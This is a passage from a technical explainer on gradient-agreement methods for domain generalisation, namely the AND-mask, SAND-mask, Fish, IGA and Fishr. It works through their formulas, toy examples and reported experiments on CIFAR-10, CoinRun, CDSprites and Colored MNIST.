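The sign test doesn't need domain labels if each example is treated as its own domain. Parascandolo and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a residual network, a common type of image classifier, in batches of 80 and compared the signs of the per-example gradients at every step.

One experiment used random labels for all the training images. Without the mask, the network memorised these labels, as earlier work had shown networks can. Raising the threshold even slightly quickly prevented this. At such thresholds, the network could still learn to classify the images with their original labels, so the mask had not stopped all learning. At higher thresholds, training accuracy on the original labels fell faster than test accuracy until the two met.

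In another experiment, only 25% of the labels were shuffled. With ordinary training, the network memorised the wrong labels, and its test accuracy peaked early and then declined. With the AND-mask, test accuracy rose slowly and steadily. On the mislabelled training images, the network trained with the AND-mask mostly predicted the correct class, so it matched the given labels far less often than chance.

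The best threshold in this experiment was 0.2, which requires at least 48 of the 80 examples to agree. Random signs pass that test about 9% of the time. If 60% of all examples push a weight in the same direction, that weight passes slightly more than half the time. At a threshold of 0.4, which requires at least 56 examples to agree, random signs pass about once in 2,200 times.

These experiments measure memorisation, and their test images come from the same source as the training images, so they are not evidence about unseen domains. Early stopping would also limit the damage from wrong labels, since the ordinary network's accuracy peaked before it declined. *Beyond Gradient Averaging in Parallel Optimization* (2024) later applied a similar idea, discarding whole gradients of small batches if the angle between them is too large. It reports better generalisation, especially with noisy labels.

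Treating each example as a domain can expose a shortcut that country labels miss, but only if the threshold is high enough. In the linear cow-and-camel model, where the background is misleading in 15% of the pictures, the absolute sum of signs at the first step is d for shape and about 0.7d for background. A threshold of 0.9 would usually separate them, but 0.2, the best value on CIFAR-10, would let both through. No threshold helps if the background matches the label in every picture. *ZIN* (2022), which studies how to learn invariant features without given domains, states the general condition that, for each spurious feature, there must be some way to divide the data so that the feature's relation to the label varies between the parts.

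### Agreement over time on CoinRun

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to collect a coin. A program generates the levels, which differ in layout, background and characters but share the same physics and goal. Parascandolo and colleagues used it for behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to imitate an expert player from recorded examples. The expert was another network they had trained on the full range of levels. They trained the imitator on 1,000 game states from each of 64 levels and tested it on 2,000 states, each from a different new level. The loss measured how far the imitator's action probabilities differed from the expert's.

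In theory, the AND-mask takes about as much time and memory as ordinary training. In practice, software such as PyTorch adds up the gradients in a batch before anyone can compare their signs. For CoinRun, Parascandolo and colleagues therefore drew each batch from a single level and compared signs over time. Their modified version of Adam keeps one extra running average for each weight,

a ← β₃ · a + (1 − β₃) · sign(g),

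where g is the current batch's gradient and β₃ sets how long the memory lasts. The weight moves only if |a| ≥ τ. Since each batch comes from a different level, a large |a| means that recent levels agreed. The mask comes after Adam's usual running averages, so Adam cannot enlarge what remains in the way described above.

The best run used β₃ = 0.79 and τ = 0.36. If a weight's gradient has been positive for a long time, a is close to 1. One negative gradient reduces it to 0.58 and a second to 0.25, which blocks the weight. After five negative gradients in a row, a is about −0.38, and the weight can move again. The filter is lenient, since random signs would pass it roughly three times in ten.

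Parascandolo and colleagues ran 1,024 trials with the mask and 1,024 with ordinary Adam. The ten best masked runs reached lower test losses than the ten best ordinary runs. They compared the lowest test loss of each run, so results on the new levels influenced at least the choice of when to stop. This applied equally to both methods, although the masked version had two more settings to tune.

The temporal mask's gain on CoinRun could come from filtering out gradient noise, a benefit unrelated to domains, as well as from finding what the levels have in common. Similar filters have since become popular in general-purpose optimisers. *Cautious Optimizers* (2024) drops the parts of an update whose sign conflicts with the current gradient, to make ordinary training faster and more stable. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) weakens updates for whole blocks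 of weights when the current gradient conflicts with the recent average, on the grounds that rapidly changing gradients are often mostly noise. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) warns that conflicting signs may reflect only random variation, and recommends recording how many weights survive a mask and how large the remaining update is. Repeating the CoinRun experiment with batches that mix all the levels would help to tell the two explanations apart.

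### Practical use

Parascandolo and colleagues described the AND-mask as one of several possible ways to make learning more consistent, and wrote that it is "unlikely to be a practical algorithm for all applications".

With a handful of labelled domains, one can compute each domain's gradient separately, so computation is not the main obstacle. Treating every example as a domain still requires a lot of computation. *ZEMA* (2026) explains that measuring how the examples' gradients differ takes extra computation and, on several processors, extra communication. *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching* (2026) calls per-example gradients "prohibitively expensive" and uses only those of the last layer.

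In federated learning, many devices or institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data, so each can serve as a separate domain. *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning* (2022) replaces the usual average of their updates with a masked one and reports improvements on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution test data.

Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) tested the AND-mask on a language model in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. They rewrote reasoning problems so that the same logical structure appeared in mathematics, medicine, law and science, and trained a model on these four domains. Averaged over three benchmarks, accuracy under domain shift was 74.6% with plain gradient averaging, 76.7% with a binary AND-mask and 78.8% with their own continuous mask, which reduces entries gradually as the domains' gradients spread apart. They argue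 that the binary mask discards useful gradients because it ignores how large a disagreement is. These results warrant caution because they come from only three random seeds, the gap between the binary and continuous masks is exactly 2.1 points on every benchmark, and the preprint contains faulty references.

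## Does the SAND-mask repair the AND-mask?

The AND-mask either keeps a gradient entry in full or deletes it. Shahtalebi and colleagues found several faults in this mask and proposed the SAND-mask ("Smoothed-AND") in 2021. It multiplies each entry by a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on whether the domain gradients agree in size as well as in sign. But at the same threshold, the two masks block practically the same entries, so training can stall in the same places.

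### What is wrong with the AND-mask

The main complaint about the AND-mask is that it creates dead zones, where it removes the updates although the loss is still high. With three domains, a weight's gradients can have eight combinations of signs. If the mask requires unanimity, only two of these, all positive and all negative, let the weight change.

Shahtalebi and colleagues also found that the AND-mask depends on momentum and the initial weights, and that tiny, noisy gradients can determine whether an entry passes the mask.

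A model with a single weight w shows how these faults are connected. Suppose the losses of three domains are ½(w − 1)², ½(w − 2)² and ½(w − 6)². Ordinary training minimises their average and ends at w = 3. With a unanimous AND-mask, a weight that starts at 0 moves up and stops at 1, where the first domain's gradient changes sign. A weight that starts at 8 moves down and stops at 6. A weight that starts between 1 and 6 never moves, so that interval is a dead zone. The final weight therefore depends on the starting point.

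Momentum changes where the weight stops. An optimiser with momentum keeps part of its previous step, typically 90%, and adds the new gradient to it. If the mask then sets the gradient to zero, the weight still moves another nine times the length of its last step. A weight that enters the dead zone with a step of 0.05 travels a further 0.45, which might carry it across a narrow dead zone, but this one is too wide. All the optimisers that Parascandolo and colleagues tried on the spirals used momentum, so their results don't show how well the mask works without it.

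On CoinRun, "Learning explanations that are hard to vary" applied the AND-mask after momentum, so momentum from earlier steps could not move blocked weights. The five best runs used momentum between 0.21 and 0.67, well below the usual 0.9. The paper also reports that it helped to apply weight decay as a separate step after the mask. Weight decay shrinks all the weights slightly, so even blocked weights kept moving towards zero.

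The AND-mask is sensitive to noise because it counts a gradient of 0.0001 as much as a large one. Once a model fits one of three domains well, that domain's gradients are close to zero and their signs are mostly noise. Even if the other two domains agree, the mask will then block about half of the updates.

Blocking so many entries also slows training. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with wrong labels, Parascandolo and colleagues got the best results with a learning rate five times as high as for ordinary training, probably because the higher rate made up for the blocked entries. *Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning* also found slower convergence with a hard mask.

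Dead zones can also be useful. The AND-mask kept a network from memorising random labels because it blocked updates where the examples' gradients disagreed. In the model with one weight, no value suits all three domains, and w = 3 is only a compromise between them. A dead zone does harm when it stops training before the network has learned the invariant feature.

### The formula

For weight j and d domains, let ḡ_j be the average of the domain gradients and s_j the average of their signs. The SAND-mask multiplies ḡ_j by

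m_j = max(0, tanh((|s_j| − τ) / σ_j²)), where σ_j² = (1/d) Σ_e (g_e,j − ḡ_j)² / ḡ_j².

The difference |s_j| − τ measures how far the sign agreement exceeds the threshold. The variance of the domain gradients divided by their squared average, σ_j², measures how much they differ relative to their typical size. Dividing by σ_j² makes the mask stricter when the gradients differ more. The tanh function is close to its input for small positive numbers and levels off at 1 for large ones. The maximum turns negative values into zero, so an entry with too little sign agreement gets no update.

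The table shows both masks applied to three domains with τ = 0.8. It also includes the geometric mean, which the AND-mask originally simplified.

| Domain gradients | σ² | SAND weight | AND update | SAND update | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.0001 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
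| 0.5, 0.4, −0.0001 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

In the first two rows, the average gradient is 0.4 and all the signs match, so the AND-mask passes both in full. In the second row, most of that average comes from one domain, and the SAND-mask cuts the update to a quarter.

The last two rows differ only in the sign of a negligible gradient. This difference reduces the update from 0.30 to 0 with the AND-mask and from 0.11 to 0 with the SAND-mask. The jump is smaller with the SAND-mask, but a tiny gradient can still block the entry's update.

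### The same dead zones

The AND-mask passes an entry if |s_j| is at least τ, and the SAND-mask gives it a positive weight if |s_j| is greater than τ. At the same threshold, both masks are therefore zero for the same entries, except where |s_j| equals τ. In the one-weight model, training with the SAND-mask at τ = 0.8 also stops at 1 or 6, but takes longer to get there.

The exception matters at τ = 1, which was the AND-mask's best setting on the spirals. At this setting, the AND-mask keeps a gradient component only if all domains agree on its sign, but the SAND-mask blocks every component because |s_j| can never exceed 1.

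The dead zones shrink only when τ is lowered. With three domains, |s_j| is 1/3 when two domains disagree with the third, so τ must be below 1/3 for the mask to keep such an entry. Below that threshold, the AND-mask becomes ordinary averaging. The SAND-mask still reduces entries on which the domains disagree, so it allows a compromise between masking and averaging that the AND-mask can't. With two domains, opposite signs give |s_j| = 0, and the entry is removed at any threshold.

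Lowering τ has a drawback, because τ also controls how strictly the mask treats differences in gradient size. At τ = 0.2, an entry with gradients 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 gets a weight of 0.77 instead of 0.25. An entry whose gradient signs split two to one across the domains gets at most 0.26, and usually less.

In the model with one weight, τ = 0.2 removes the dead zone. The weight then moves towards 3 from any starting point, but very slowly, because the average gradient shrinks near the minimum while the disagreement stays the same. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, moving the weight from 1 to within 0.1 of the minimum takes almost 600 times as many steps as ordinary training.

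Masked training also ends at the same point as ordinary training. More generally, if a mask gives every entry a positive weight, the masked gradient is zero only where the pooled gradient is zero. With such a mask, plain gradient descent can therefore stop only at points where ordinary training could also stop. The mask may still steer it towards a different one of these points, but it can't stop training from reaching a compromise the way a dead zone does.

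### What the sizes add

The SAND-mask compares gradient sizes across domains, which restores some of the geometric mean's effect that Parascandolo and colleagues lost when they replaced it with a sign test. In the earlier example with curvatures (0.05, 1) and (1, 0.05), the AND-mask has no effect, but the SAND-mask with τ = 0.8 slows plain gradient descent to 24% of its ordinary speed. The geometric mean slows it to 43%.

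It also makes more thresholds useful, because the SAND-mask becomes stricter about size as τ rises, even where the AND-mask would stay the same.

Adam can undo much of this scaling, as it would with the geometric mean. If the SAND-mask multiplies a gradient entry by 0.25 at every update, Adam's steps stay practically the same, so the smooth part of the mask matters mainly when its value varies between updates.

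The comparison of gradient sizes also misses some spurious features. In the linear cow-and-camel model, the first gradients for the background weight have the same sign and sizes of 0.6 and 0.8. Their relative variance is only 0.02, so at τ = 0.8 the mask multiplies the background gradient by a factor of almost 1. A threshold of 0.99 would reduce this factor to 0.45 and still pass the shape gradient in full at the first step, when it is the same in both countries. Later in training, noise makes the shape gradients differ too, so such a high threshold would also suppress them.

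### Late shortcuts and many domains

Neither the AND-mask nor the SAND-mask changes the loss, so even after the network has learned the invariant feature, any shortcut that lowers the loss a little more can still be learned through the gradient entries that pass the mask. A penalty can prevent this because it adds a term to the loss that grows when the domains disagree. If learning a shortcut further would raise the penalty by more than it lowers the classification loss, the total loss would rise, so training would not continue in that direction.

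Comparing gradient sizes is more useful when there are fewer domains. With 16 domains, random signs all match only once in 32,768 times, so a unanimous sign test removes almost all the noise, and comparing sizes then mostly weakens useful updates. For example, with τ = 0.9, the SAND-mask multiplies a useful entry by about 0.4 if its average gradient is twice as large as its variation between domains. The multiplier is about 0.17 for a purely random entry that passes the sign test. With three domains, a quarter of random entries pass the sign test, so there is more noise for the size comparison to reduce.

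### Later soft masks

*Gradient Masked Averaging for Federated Learning* (2022) addresses the slow convergence more directly. Its mask keeps an entry in full if the sign agreement |s_j| reaches τ, and otherwise multiplies it by |s_j| instead of zero. When two institutions' gradients have the opposite sign to a third's, the shared model still takes a third of the average step. The model with one weight then reaches w = 3 at a third of the ordinary speed, so the dead zone disappears and training again ends at the compromise.

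The paper states that every weight gets an update, but a weight gets none when the institutions split equally on the sign of its gradient, because |s_j| is then zero. The convergence proof avoids this problem by assuming random masks that are independent of the gradients and keep each entry with an average probability of at least α. Under that assumption, the bound on the number of training rounds grows in proportion to 1/α². A mask based on gradient signs does not meet the assumption, because it depends on the gradients.

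Cheng and colleagues (2026) multiply each entry by exp(−τV), where V is the variance of the domain gradients. This weight is never exactly zero, so it creates no dead zones. But they don't divide the variance by the squared average, so the mask depends on the overall size of the gradients. With their τ of 0.5, gradients of 0.9 and −0.7 get a weight of 0.73. If both gradients are a hundred times smaller, the weight is 0.99997, although the domains disagree just as much.

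The SAND-mask paper also says that a large τ makes the SAND-mask approach the AND-mask, but the formula doesn't support this. As τ grows, the weight goes to zero whenever the gradients differ at all. The gradients 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, which the AND-mask passes in full, would get a weight of about 0.000003 at τ = 100.

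## How does Fish reward agreeing gradients?

The AND-mask and the SAND-mask remove parts of an update but leave the loss unchanged. Shi and colleagues instead add to the loss a term that falls when the domain gradients point in similar directions. Minimising this loss directly takes a lot of computation, so they developed Fish, which approximates the minimisation by training on one domain after another.

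### The objective

Let g_1, …, g_S be the gradients of S training domains at weights θ, and let M(θ) be the mean of the inner products g_i · g_j over all pairs of different domains. Shi and colleagues want to minimise

L(θ) − γ · M(θ),

where L is the ordinary average loss and γ sets how much agreement counts. They call this objective *inter-domain gradient matching*. Because of the minus sign, training can accept a higher average loss in return for gradients that agree better.

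The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of domains, but S gradients are enough to compute M, because

Σ_{i≠j} g_i · g_j = ‖Σ_i g_i‖² − Σ_i ‖g_i‖².

For the gradients used earlier, (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.7, 0.3), the right-hand side is 0.53 − 1.55 = −1.02. This is twice their inner product of −0.51, because the pair counts once in each order.

Unlike sign agreement, the inner product does not change when the coordinates are rotated. The gradients (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an inner product of −3 both before and after the 45-degree rotation that made the AND-mask delete the whole update.

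The difficulty is that gradient descent on this objective needs the gradient of M, and M already consists of gradients. For two domains with Hessians H_1 and H_2,

∇(g_1 · g_2) = H_1 g_2 + H_2 g_1.

Software can compute these products without storing a full Hessian, but differentiating through the gradient computation takes extra time and memory at every step. In one of Shi and colleagues' experiments, Fish ran about ten times as fast as direct optimisation.

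### The algorithm

Fish repeats the following steps:

1. Copy the weights θ to a second set of weights, θ̃.
2. Put the training domains in random order.
3. For each domain in turn, draw a batch, compute its gradient at the copy's current weights, and move the copy one small step of size α down that gradient.
4. Move the original weights part of the way to the copy: θ ← θ + ε(θ̃ − θ).

Fish never compares two gradients. With ε = 1, it is gradient descent on batches that each come from a single domain. Shi and colleagues used ε between 0.01 and 0.1 on their larger data sets. When there were many domains, they sampled only five or ten at random for each round.

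### Where the inner product comes from

Suppose there are two domains and the copy visits domain 1 first. Its first step moves it by −αg_1. At the new position, the gradient of domain 2 has changed from g_2 to approximately g_2 − αH_2 g_1. After both steps, the displacement is

θ − θ̃ ≈ α(g_1 + g_2) − α²H_2 g_1.

If the copy visits domain 2 first, the last term is α²H_1 g_2 instead. The average over the two orders is

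α(g_1 + g_2) − (α²/2)(H_1 g_2 + H_2 g_1) = α(g_1 + g_2) − (α²/2)∇(g_1 · g_2).

The first term is the ordinary gradient step. The weights move in the opposite direction to this displacement, so the second term pushes them towards a larger inner product. Fish obtains the second-derivative information without computing it, because the gradient in the second step already reflects the first. The random order matters, since a fixed order would leave only one of the two products, which in general is not the gradient of the inner product. (One line of the published derivation has a plus sign before the second term, but the lines before and after it have the correct minus.)

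Applying the same calculation to every pair of S domains gives an average displacement of

αS · (∇L − (α(S − 1)/4) · ∇M).

Fish therefore implicitly sets γ to α(S − 1)/4, which is α/4 for two domains and α/2 for three. The coefficient in Shi and colleagues' general formula doesn't grow with S in this way. The slip doesn't affect their theorem, which concerns only the direction of the second term.

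### The debt to Reptile

Fish takes both its procedure and its derivation from *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018). Meta-learning looks for starting weights from which a network can learn a new task from a few examples. The paper's method, Reptile, copies the weights, trains the copy for several steps on a single task, and moves the original weights part of the way towards the copy. Nichol and colleagues showed that this favours gradient agreement between different batches of the same task. Fish takes each step on a different domain, so it favours gradient agreement between domains.

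The two methods also differ in purpose. Reptile's starting weights still need training on examples of the new task, whereas a domain-generalisation model has to work on a new domain without further training.

Later work has brought gradient matching back to meta-learning. In *Domain-Generalization to Improve Learning in Meta-Learning Algorithms*, Anjum, Stockman and colleagues (2025) match the gradient at the current weights with the gradient at slightly perturbed weights, but do not compare domains with each other.

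### A check with one weight

A model has one weight θ and is trained on two domains with losses θ²/2 and 3θ²/2. Both losses have their minimum at θ = 0. At θ = 1, the gradients are 1 and 3. With α = 0.1, the copy moves from 1 to 0.9 on the first domain and then to 0.63 on the second, where the gradient is 2.7 instead of 3. In the other order, it moves to 0.7 and again ends at 0.63.

The displacement is 0.37 either way, and the formula gives the same number. The ordinary part is 0.1 × (1 + 3) = 0.40. The inner product is 3θ², and its gradient at θ = 1 is 6, so the inner-product part is (0.1²/2) × 6 = 0.03. Subtracting this from the ordinary part gives 0.40 − 0.03 = 0.37.

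This also shows a weakness in the objective. The two gradients point in the same direction for every θ other than zero, so there is no disagreement to correct. The extra term still holds the weight back from the domains' shared minimum, because the raw inner product rewards large gradients and the gradients grow with distance from the minimum.

The inner product can be split into two parts. If ḡ is the average of the two gradients and V = ¼‖g_1 − g_2‖² is their variance, then

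g_1 · g_2 = ‖ḡ‖² − V.

In the example this is 4 − 1 = 3. Raising the inner product therefore reduces the differences between the domains, as intended, but it also rewards a large average gradient, which usually means the model has not finished learning.

Near a shared minimum, this second effect is strongest for the weights on which the domains agree. In the earlier example with diagonal Hessians, a weight with curvatures of 0.05 and 1 has the same average curvature as one with 0.525 in both domains. The term that slows a weight is proportional to the product of the two curvatures, which is 0.05 for the first weight and about 0.28 for the second, so it slows the weight on which the domains agree more than five times as strongly. The geometric mean that inspired the AND-mask instead slows the weights on which the domains disagree.

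With a large γ, the raw objective can have no minimum. In the one-weight model it equals θ² − 3γθ², so training would send θ to infinity if γ were greater than 1/3. When Shi and colleagues optimised the objective directly, they used the normalised inner product, or cosine, "to avoid exploding gradient". In this example the cosine is 1 wherever it is defined, so it wouldn't push the weight in either direction. However, the derivation of Fish produces the raw product, so Fish and the direct version in their experiments have slightly different objectives.

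### How strong is the alignment term?

Shi and colleagues proved that subtracting the ordinary gradient step from Fish's average displacement leaves a remainder whose direction approaches that of the alignment term as α goes to zero. But the alignment term also becomes negligible relative to the ordinary gradient step in this limit. In the one-weight example, it is 7.5% of that step at α = 0.1, 0.75% at α = 0.01 and 0.075% at α = 0.001.

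Shi and colleagues trained on three hospitals in their tumour-detection experiment, using plain stochastic gradient descent with α = 0.001, which corresponds to an implicit γ of only 0.0005. The alignment term could still matter if the loss has very high curvature, since its size depends on α times the Hessian. A larger α or more steps per round would strengthen the term, but Nichol and colleagues warn that the approximation holds only while α times the number of steps is small.

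Fish has no separate setting for γ, so Shi and colleagues also derived *SmoothFish*, which isolates the part of the displacement that differs from the ordinary gradient and multiplies it by a chosen factor. A factor of 0 gives ordinary training and a factor of 1 gives Fish. They report that changing this factor made little difference on six real-world data sets, which suggests that the strength of the alignment term does not drive the results there.

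Moving a fraction ε of the way to the copy keeps more of the alignment term than multiplying the learning rate by ε and keeping the full displacement. With ε = 0.5, Fish would move the weight in the example by 0.185. Taking both steps at half the learning rate would move it by 0.1925, and without the alignment term it would move by 0.2. *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) derives the general result that the partial move scales the second-order term by ε, whereas smaller steps scale it by ε².

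Baumann and colleagues trained language models on one data distribution at a time, as Reptile does, and found that a partial move often improved average performance across the training distributions. In their analysis, a partial move helps when the full move would overshoot the minimum of the average loss, and this benefit does not require gradients from different domains to agree. Part of any gain from Fish might therefore come from the partial move itself.

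### Compromises and fluctuation

Fish doesn't create dead zones. In the earlier model with losses ½(w − 1)², ½(w − 2)² and ½(w − 6)², it settles around the compromise of w = 3 from any starting point, as ordinary training does.

It does not stay exactly there, because each step pulls the copy towards a single domain. With α = 0.1, a copy that starts at 3 and visits the domains in the order 1, 2, 6 ends at 3.048. In the reverse order it ends at 2.953. A small ε reduces this movement but doesn't eliminate it.

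In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) see this as a serious problem when domains differ a lot. On Colored MNIST and PACS, they found that the angles between Fish's updates and the domain gradients fluctuated considerably, with no significant improvement over ordinary training. They propose a rival method that trains a separate copy of the model for each domain and then combines the displacements.

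Gradient matching also does not determine how much weight each step should get. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) points out that many different weightings of the steps produce an alignment term. With two domains, if the final update weights the first step by a and the second by b, the alignment term is (α²b/2)∇(g_1 · g_2), so it appears whenever b is positive. Fish weights all steps equally, while the paper's proposed method gives later steps less weight. Since both match gradients, matching alone cannot explain why one would generalise better than the other.

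### Matching gradients by their variance

A closely related method penalises the differences between domain gradients directly. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, call it *Inter-environment Gradient Alignment*, or IGA. (Cheng and colleagues use the same initials for their continuous mask, which is a different method.) IGA minimises

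L(θ − α∇L(θ)) + λ · V(θ),

where V is the variance of the domain gradients, summed over all weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first part is the average loss after one ordinary gradient step.

Koyama and Yamaguchi want a model whose features have the same relation to the label in every domain. They derive the penalty by comparing two predictions, one from the model after a small gradient step on a single domain and one from the model after a small step on all domains. The first represents the best prediction for that domain, and the second represents the general prediction. To a first approximation, the gap between them is small if the domain gradients are similar.

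*Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) describes a simpler form that uses the loss at the current weights, without the extra step. Omitting that step can make a large difference, as one of Koyama and Yamaguchi's examples shows. The target is Y = X₁ + noise, and a second input is X₂ = E · Y + noise, where E varies between domains. The invariant solution is to predict X₁, with weights (1, 0), but the domain gradients are equal only at (2, 0). An ordinary gradient step from there with α = 0.5 leads to (1, 0). Without this step, a very strong penalty would leave the model predicting 2X₁. If X₁ and the noise each have a variance of 1, the mean squared error would be 2, the same as for always predicting zero.

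On Colored MNIST with a quarter of the labels flipped, no model that ignores colour can exceed 75% accuracy. Koyama and Yamaguchi reported worst-domain accuracies of 62.0% for IGA, 59.2% for invariant risk minimisation and 17.2% for ordinary training. On Aubin and colleagues' linear version of the spirals, IGA was much closer to ordinary training. Its error was 36% with five domains and 3% with ten, compared with 37% and 6% for ordinary training. Mixing the inputs, which defeats the AND-mask on this problem, barely changed IGA's error.

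IGA's main practical limitation is batch size, because noise from small batches looks like disagreement between domains. Koyama and Yamaguchi had to compute gradients on the full training set and could not train a good model with smaller batches, which kept them from using larger data sets. Suppose the true gradient of a single weight is 1 in both domains, and a batch estimates it with a standard deviation of 2. The true variance between the domains is zero, but the expected variance of the two estimates is 2. The inner product doesn't have this bias. If the batches are independent, its expected value is 1 × 1 = 1, which is the true value.

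### Does Fish avoid IGA's problem?

Shi and colleagues criticise how IGA handles the case where ordinary training finds weights that are optimal in every training domain. All the domain gradients are then zero, so their variance is also zero, and IGA's penalty does not steer training towards a different solution, even if this one relies on shortcuts. They argue that Fish avoids the problem because it favours other solutions as long as the gradients align.

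The criticism of IGA is correct, but it applies equally to Fish. If g_1 and g_2 are both zero, then H_1 g_2 + H_2 g_1 is also zero. With full batches, the copy doesn't move on any domain, so Fish leaves the weights unchanged. A large γ in the raw objective could make such a point unstable, as it does in the one-weight model, but in that model it drives the weight to infinity. The normalised product is undefined when both gradients are zero, because its denominator is zero.

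Fish and IGA are closer than this criticism suggests. The comparison of 0.37 with 0.40 is between Fish and a single large step. But when Shi and colleagues compared the gradients of Fish and ordinary training during learning, they gave both the same number of small steps. In the one-weight model, two ordinary steps at α = 0.1 go from 1 to 0.8 and then to 0.64.

| Method | Distance moved from θ = 1 |
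|---|---|
| One large step, with both gradients taken at the start | 0.40 |
| Fish, before the partial move | 0.37 |
| Two small steps on the average loss | 0.36 |

Ordinary training in small steps has a second-order term of its own, −(α²/2)∇‖ḡ‖². Fish's term is −(α²/2)∇(‖ḡ‖² − V). The difference between the two displacements is therefore

(α²/2)∇V,

which amounts to a small step down IGA's penalty. In the example V = θ², so the difference is 0.01. If both methods move the same fraction ε towards their copies, the difference is ε times as large but has the same direction. For two domains and to second order, what Fish adds to an equal number of ordinary steps is thus a weak version of the method that Shi and colleagues criticise.

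### The linear example

Shi and colleagues' first experiment uses the toy problem with four binary features mentioned at the start. In each domain, half the examples have no active features and the label 0. Another 40% have both the invariant feature and the domain's own feature active, and the label 1. In the remaining 10%, only the invariant feature is active, and 30% of these examples have the label 1.

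These shares add up to the figures given earlier. The invariant feature gives 50 + 40 + 3 = 93%, while a domain's own feature gives 50 + 40 + 7 = 97% in that domain and 50 + 7 = 57% in the others. Ordinary training fell from 97% to 57% on the third domain, whereas Fish and direct optimisation of the objective both reached 93% on the training domains and on the third.

The whole difference in accuracy comes from how the models classify one input. The third domain's own feature never occurs in training, and the models give it a weight of zero. They therefore treat the 40% of examples in which it is active the same as the ambiguous 10% in which only the invariant feature is active. Predicting 1 for that input lowers training accuracy by 4 percentage points and raises accuracy on the third domain by 36.

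Fish could also fail on this problem, which Shi and colleagues cite as a case where both ordinary training and IGA could fail. With squared error as the loss, the weights (0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 0) and a constant of zero predict the average label for every training input, so both domain gradients are zero. Starting from zero weights, Fish with full batches and a small enough α would eventually reach this solution, just like ordinary training, and would also score 57% on the third domain.

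The reported 93% must therefore depend on a different loss or on when training stopped. The published weights are compatible with an early stop, since the largest is 0.4 for Fish and 3.3 for ordinary training. The crucial decision, how to classify an input with only the invariant feature, is also very close, because the rounded weights give an output of 0.1 with ordinary training and 0.0 with Fish. If the cut-off between the classes were zero, ordinary training's published weights would give 93% accuracy in all three domains, which contradicts the reported accuracies.

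### Coloured shapes

The second experiment tests a neural network and gives much stronger evidence. Shi and colleagues built CDSprites-N from dSprites, a collection of simple white shapes in different sizes, positions and rotations. The network has to tell squares from ovals. Each of the N training domains has two colours of its own, one for each shape, so colour predicts the label perfectly within a domain. In the test data, each shape's colour is chosen at random from those used in training.

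The network can solve the training task by memorising 2N colours or by learning the two shapes. Shi and colleagues varied N from 5 to 50 and averaged five runs. Training accuracy was always 100%, so it did not show which solution the network had learned. With ordinary training, test accuracy stayed close to chance (50%) until there were 20 domains, and reached 95% only with 40 or more. With Fish and direct optimisation, it exceeded 90% from 10 domains and came close to 100% from 20.

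More domains help ordinary training because the network has more colours to memorise while the shapes stay the same. Fish needed far fewer domains to get the network to switch from colour to shape.

Moving partway towards a copy cannot explain this result on its own, because Reptile does the same. Reptile's test accuracy was 50% for every N, and with more than 20 domains even its training accuracy levelled off at 56%. The steps also have to come from different domains, and a test with randomly grouped data supports this.

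A simple linear model would not reproduce Fish's advantage. Suppose the model has one weight for shape and one for each domain's pair of colours, all starting at zero, with each feature coded as +1 or −1 to match the label. Under both Fish and ordinary training, every training image then changes the shape weight and its own domain's colour weight by the same amount. The shape weight therefore always equals the sum of the colour weights, and if the N domains are treated equally, each colour weight is 1/N of the shape weight. With two or more domains, both methods would classify by shape. The failure of ordinary training, and Fish's advantage over it, must therefore come from the way a convolutional network learns its features. Shi and colleagues designed the data with these networks' known preference for texture over shape in mind.

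## What does Fishr match across domains?

Fishr computes the variance of the per-example gradients in each training domain and matches it across domains, whereas Fish and IGA compare the domains' average gradients. Ramé and colleagues chose the variance because it is related to the curvature of the loss through the Fisher information matrix, after which Fishr is named. Matching the variance also tends to equalise the domains' losses, and on some data this effect may account for most of Fishr's benefit.

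### The penalty

Write v_e for the list of gradient variances in domain e, with one entry per weight, and v for the average of these lists over all m domains. Fishr minimises

(1/m) · Σ_e L_e(θ) + λ · (1/m) · Σ_e ‖v_e − v‖².

The first part is the ordinary average loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the earlier example with three photographs from each country, the second weight had average gradients of 0.4 and 0.3 but variances of 0.01 and 1. The mean variance is 0.505, and each domain's variance differs from it by 0.495, so this weight adds 0.245 to Fishr's penalty. IGA's penalty for the same weight would be 0.0025, because the averages nearly agree.

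Fishr can also miss a conflict that the other methods detect. If one domain's gradients for a weight are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and another's are −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5, both variances are 0.01 and the penalty is zero, even though the domains push the weight in opposite directions.

### Training with Fishr

Fishr needs a separate gradient for every example, and Ramé and colleagues could not fit these into memory for all the weights of a ResNet-50, a common image network. On large networks they therefore apply the penalty only to the last layer, a linear classifier that turns the network's features into class scores. With two classes, an example's gradient for the weight on feature k is

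(ŷ − y) · z_k,

where ŷ is the predicted probability of class 1, y is the label (0 or 1) and z_k is the value of the feature. Once the network has made its predictions, these gradients take only a multiplication each. The penalty still changes the earlier layers, because they produce the features. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch from each domain and compute the average loss.
2. Compute the per-example gradients in the last layer and their variance in each domain.
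3. Update a moving average of each domain's variance.
4. After a warm-up period of ordinary training, add λ times the penalty to the loss.
5. Update all the network's weights with the gradient of the total.

The moving average reduces the batch noise that also hampers IGA. Suppose two domains have the same true variance σ² and normally distributed gradients. With batches of 32, the two estimates typically differ by about 36% of σ². The moving average is

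v̄_e ← γ · v̄_e + (1 − γ) · v_e,

and with γ = 0.95 the typical difference falls to about 6%.

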